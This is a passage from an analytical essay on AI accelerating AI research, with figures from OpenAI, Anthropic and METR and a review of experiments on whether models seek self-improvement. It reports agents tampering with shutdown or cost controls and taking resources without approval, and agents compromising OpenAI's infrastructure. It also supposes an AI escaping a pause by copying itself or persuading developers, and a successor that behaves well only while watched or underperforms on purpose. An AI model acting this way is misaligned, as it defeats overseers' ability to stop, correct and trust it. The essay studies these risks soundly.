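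In Solomonoff's equations the motive was *R*, the rate at which people spend money on artificial researchers, and these bills show *R* in practice. His *c*, the ratio of the whole research community to its human members, would be about 4.1 at OpenAI if an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, which it clearly isn't. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such figures suggest, because the tasks that agents do badly become bottlenecks.

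In November the company published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), about where the agents do well and badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which are estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
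| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. All these figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers presumably keep much of the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so agents may not be able to do 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks in AI research.

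People decide what research the agents do. In September OpenAI sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that very little of it was high-level planning. The company wrote that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Some of these people have doubts. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of faster progress the same weekend as the September post. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In its post, the company also conceded that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that a rapid version might not be desirable. It gave cheaper AI and automated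 safety research as reasons to continue, to which Vinge would have added competition.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures describe the work agents do, while METR tried to measure how much such work affects the resulting models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, headcounts, training compute and the test scores of released and unreleased models.

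The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before came from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR offered for the 1.4 figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

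METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as it was, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without that help.

To double the overall pace, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explained why with a simple model. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, progress on algorithms has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that their output is proportional to

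√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power growing as before, developers need nine times as much labour to triple their output. Cotra allowed for smaller speedups and got a range of four to nine. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She called the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from their internal models. Such a speedup means that several times as much research now gets done for each hour of human judgement as before.

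Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra described the July 2026 version of its safety policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought, based on METR's assessment, that it already had.

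In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree about how much AI was speeding up research, and neither the threshold nor METR's estimate depends on what the models want. Anthropic directs and funds its research whether or not Claude would choose to become more capable.

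### Would a model improve itself without being told to?

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to address this question directly. Many AI systems have improved themselves on instruction, as in *Hyperagents*, but this is evidence only of their ability to do so. Evidence of the drive would require a model to choose to improve itself because that served some other goal.

The closest experiment concerns system prompts, the standing instructions a language model reads before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write their own. A model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model went through this loop three times in each of three modes, for 54 runs in all. Stroganov told the model to create a better version of itself in "improvement"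 mode and to make itself happier in "happiness" mode. In "freedom" mode, he told it that it had no assigned goal, could decide what to do with the tools, and could stop at once.

In the 18 freedom runs, the models wrote 134 new system prompts, an average of more than seven a run. The models differed widely, and across all three modes these differences mattered more than the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, chose to stop in only one run in nine. Stroganov let another of its runs, in improvement mode, go on for 101 rounds, and the model was still adding material. The mode did matter for Grok-4, which settled on a prompt in freedom and happiness modes but not in improvement mode.

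Stroganov had put GPT-4o in a loop built for editing prompts and given it little else to do, so its apparent self-improvement in freedom mode is poor evidence of a drive to improve itself. Longer instructions may not be better, and they don't change the underlying model.

The Claude models' decision to stop is equally hard to interpret. They may have had no drive to improve. But Omohundro's argument also predicts that a system will stop when it no longer expects its changes to be worth the effort, as the chess robot did after four rewrites. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because in freedom mode the models had no other goal that a better prompt might have helped them achieve.

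A second experiment supplied such goals but left out self-improvement. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one, an agent had to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval. These shortcuts are small examples of self-preservation and resource acquisition.

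The researchers also varied the conditions, for example by telling the agents that success was critical, permitting the shortcut, or blocking the official route. With eight versions of each task and three attempts at each, they collected 1,680 results. The agents took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

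The models sometimes pursued instrumental goals against the rules, mostly when they could not finish the task otherwise. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence in general, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warned that such an action does not show why a model took it. They also listed eight earlier studies of related behaviour, from resisting shutdown to leaking information, but self-improvement was not the named subject of any of them.

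The gap is easy to see when the designs stand side by side.

| Test | Instruction to improve itself | Means of changing itself | Separate task that improvement would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov, improvement mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stroganov, freedom mode | No | Yes | No |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

A direct test would need "no" in the first column and "yes" in the other two. Researchers could give an agent a long list of ordinary problems and include a tool for retraining itself among its other tools, without mentioning it. They would then shorten the list until retraining would take more effort than it saved. An agent with the drive should retrain itself when it has 10,000 problems left but not when it has ten. An agent that retrained itself in both cases, or in neither, would not be following Omohundro's reasoning.

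### The drive in 2025

Yudkowsky still expects AIs to have the drive to improve themselves that he first outlined in 2001. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the book's online material, repeats the old argument that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because a smarter agent can probably get more of whatever it wants. It doesn't address goals that end soon, or Gallow's doubts about how many possible goals would make an AI want to improve itself.

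The page is more cautious about present systems, which cannot rebuild themselves at will because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. A note adds that they probably do not yet prefer to be different. When someone asked ChatGPT about this in the summer of 2025, it replied that it would like a better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion. The note gives this answer little weight, since language models will also say that they are hungry. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at what models do when improvement requires giving something up.

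The page's main point is that an AI that fixes its flaws will fix what *it* considers flaws. A murderer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined does not necessarily become kinder, and an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to make itself care. If its developers had managed to give it some humane goals, it might decide on reflection that it doesn't want them.

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which has one goal and protects it, an AI with many conflicting drives may have to give up some of them to satisfy the others. It could therefore count a change in its goals as an improvement. Salib's objection that an AI would fear for its goals would then have less force, at least for changes the AI understood and chose, though the AI would still have reason to fear accidental ones.

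### When the developers want to stop

If developers already want more capable AI, a machine that also wants it may make little difference to the pace of improvement at first. It makes a difference when the developers and the machine want different things.

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Much of the work stopped, then resumed under tighter controls. The company's account does not suggest that the agents were trying to improve themselves. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, but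 researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction.

The pressure to keep computers busy came from the organization, much as Drexler expected. A manager can relieve that pressure by changing the budget or the instructions. Under the combined argument, however, a machine might continue even after the manager had changed both to pause the work. If an AI had a lasting goal that greater capability would help it achieve, it might look for a way around the pause, as Omohundro warned. It might copy itself to a computer that its developers didn't control, or persuade one of them that the pause was unnecessary.

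One of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* is a small version of this problem. An agent has to save a training run that a cost-control system is about to end. It can store the model's weights and ask for an extension, or it can disable the controls. The agent is not the model in training, and somebody told it to preserve the run, so it doesn't need a self-improvement drive to disable the controls. An agent that pursues an ordinary instruction too single-mindedly can end up working against the people who want to stop.

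The second difference is whose goals the improved system serves. Suppose developers order the chess robot to design a better machine for sorting mail. They have supplied the motive, and if the robot follows instructions, they get a better mail sorter. But if its goal is still to win at chess, it has a reason to design a successor that sorts mail while anyone is watching and works on chess the rest of the time. If it cannot do that safely, it may have a reason to do the job badly, since a powerful mail sorter might take the computers it uses to play chess.

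The developers can protect themselves by checking the design, but this gets harder as machines do more of the work. With agents running 3.1 hours for every hour that people work, OpenAI's researchers would have to review the agents' work three times as fast as the agents produced it to see all of it, even if they did nothing else. At thirty hours, they would have to rely on other AIs for most of the checking, and those AIs might have goals of their own.
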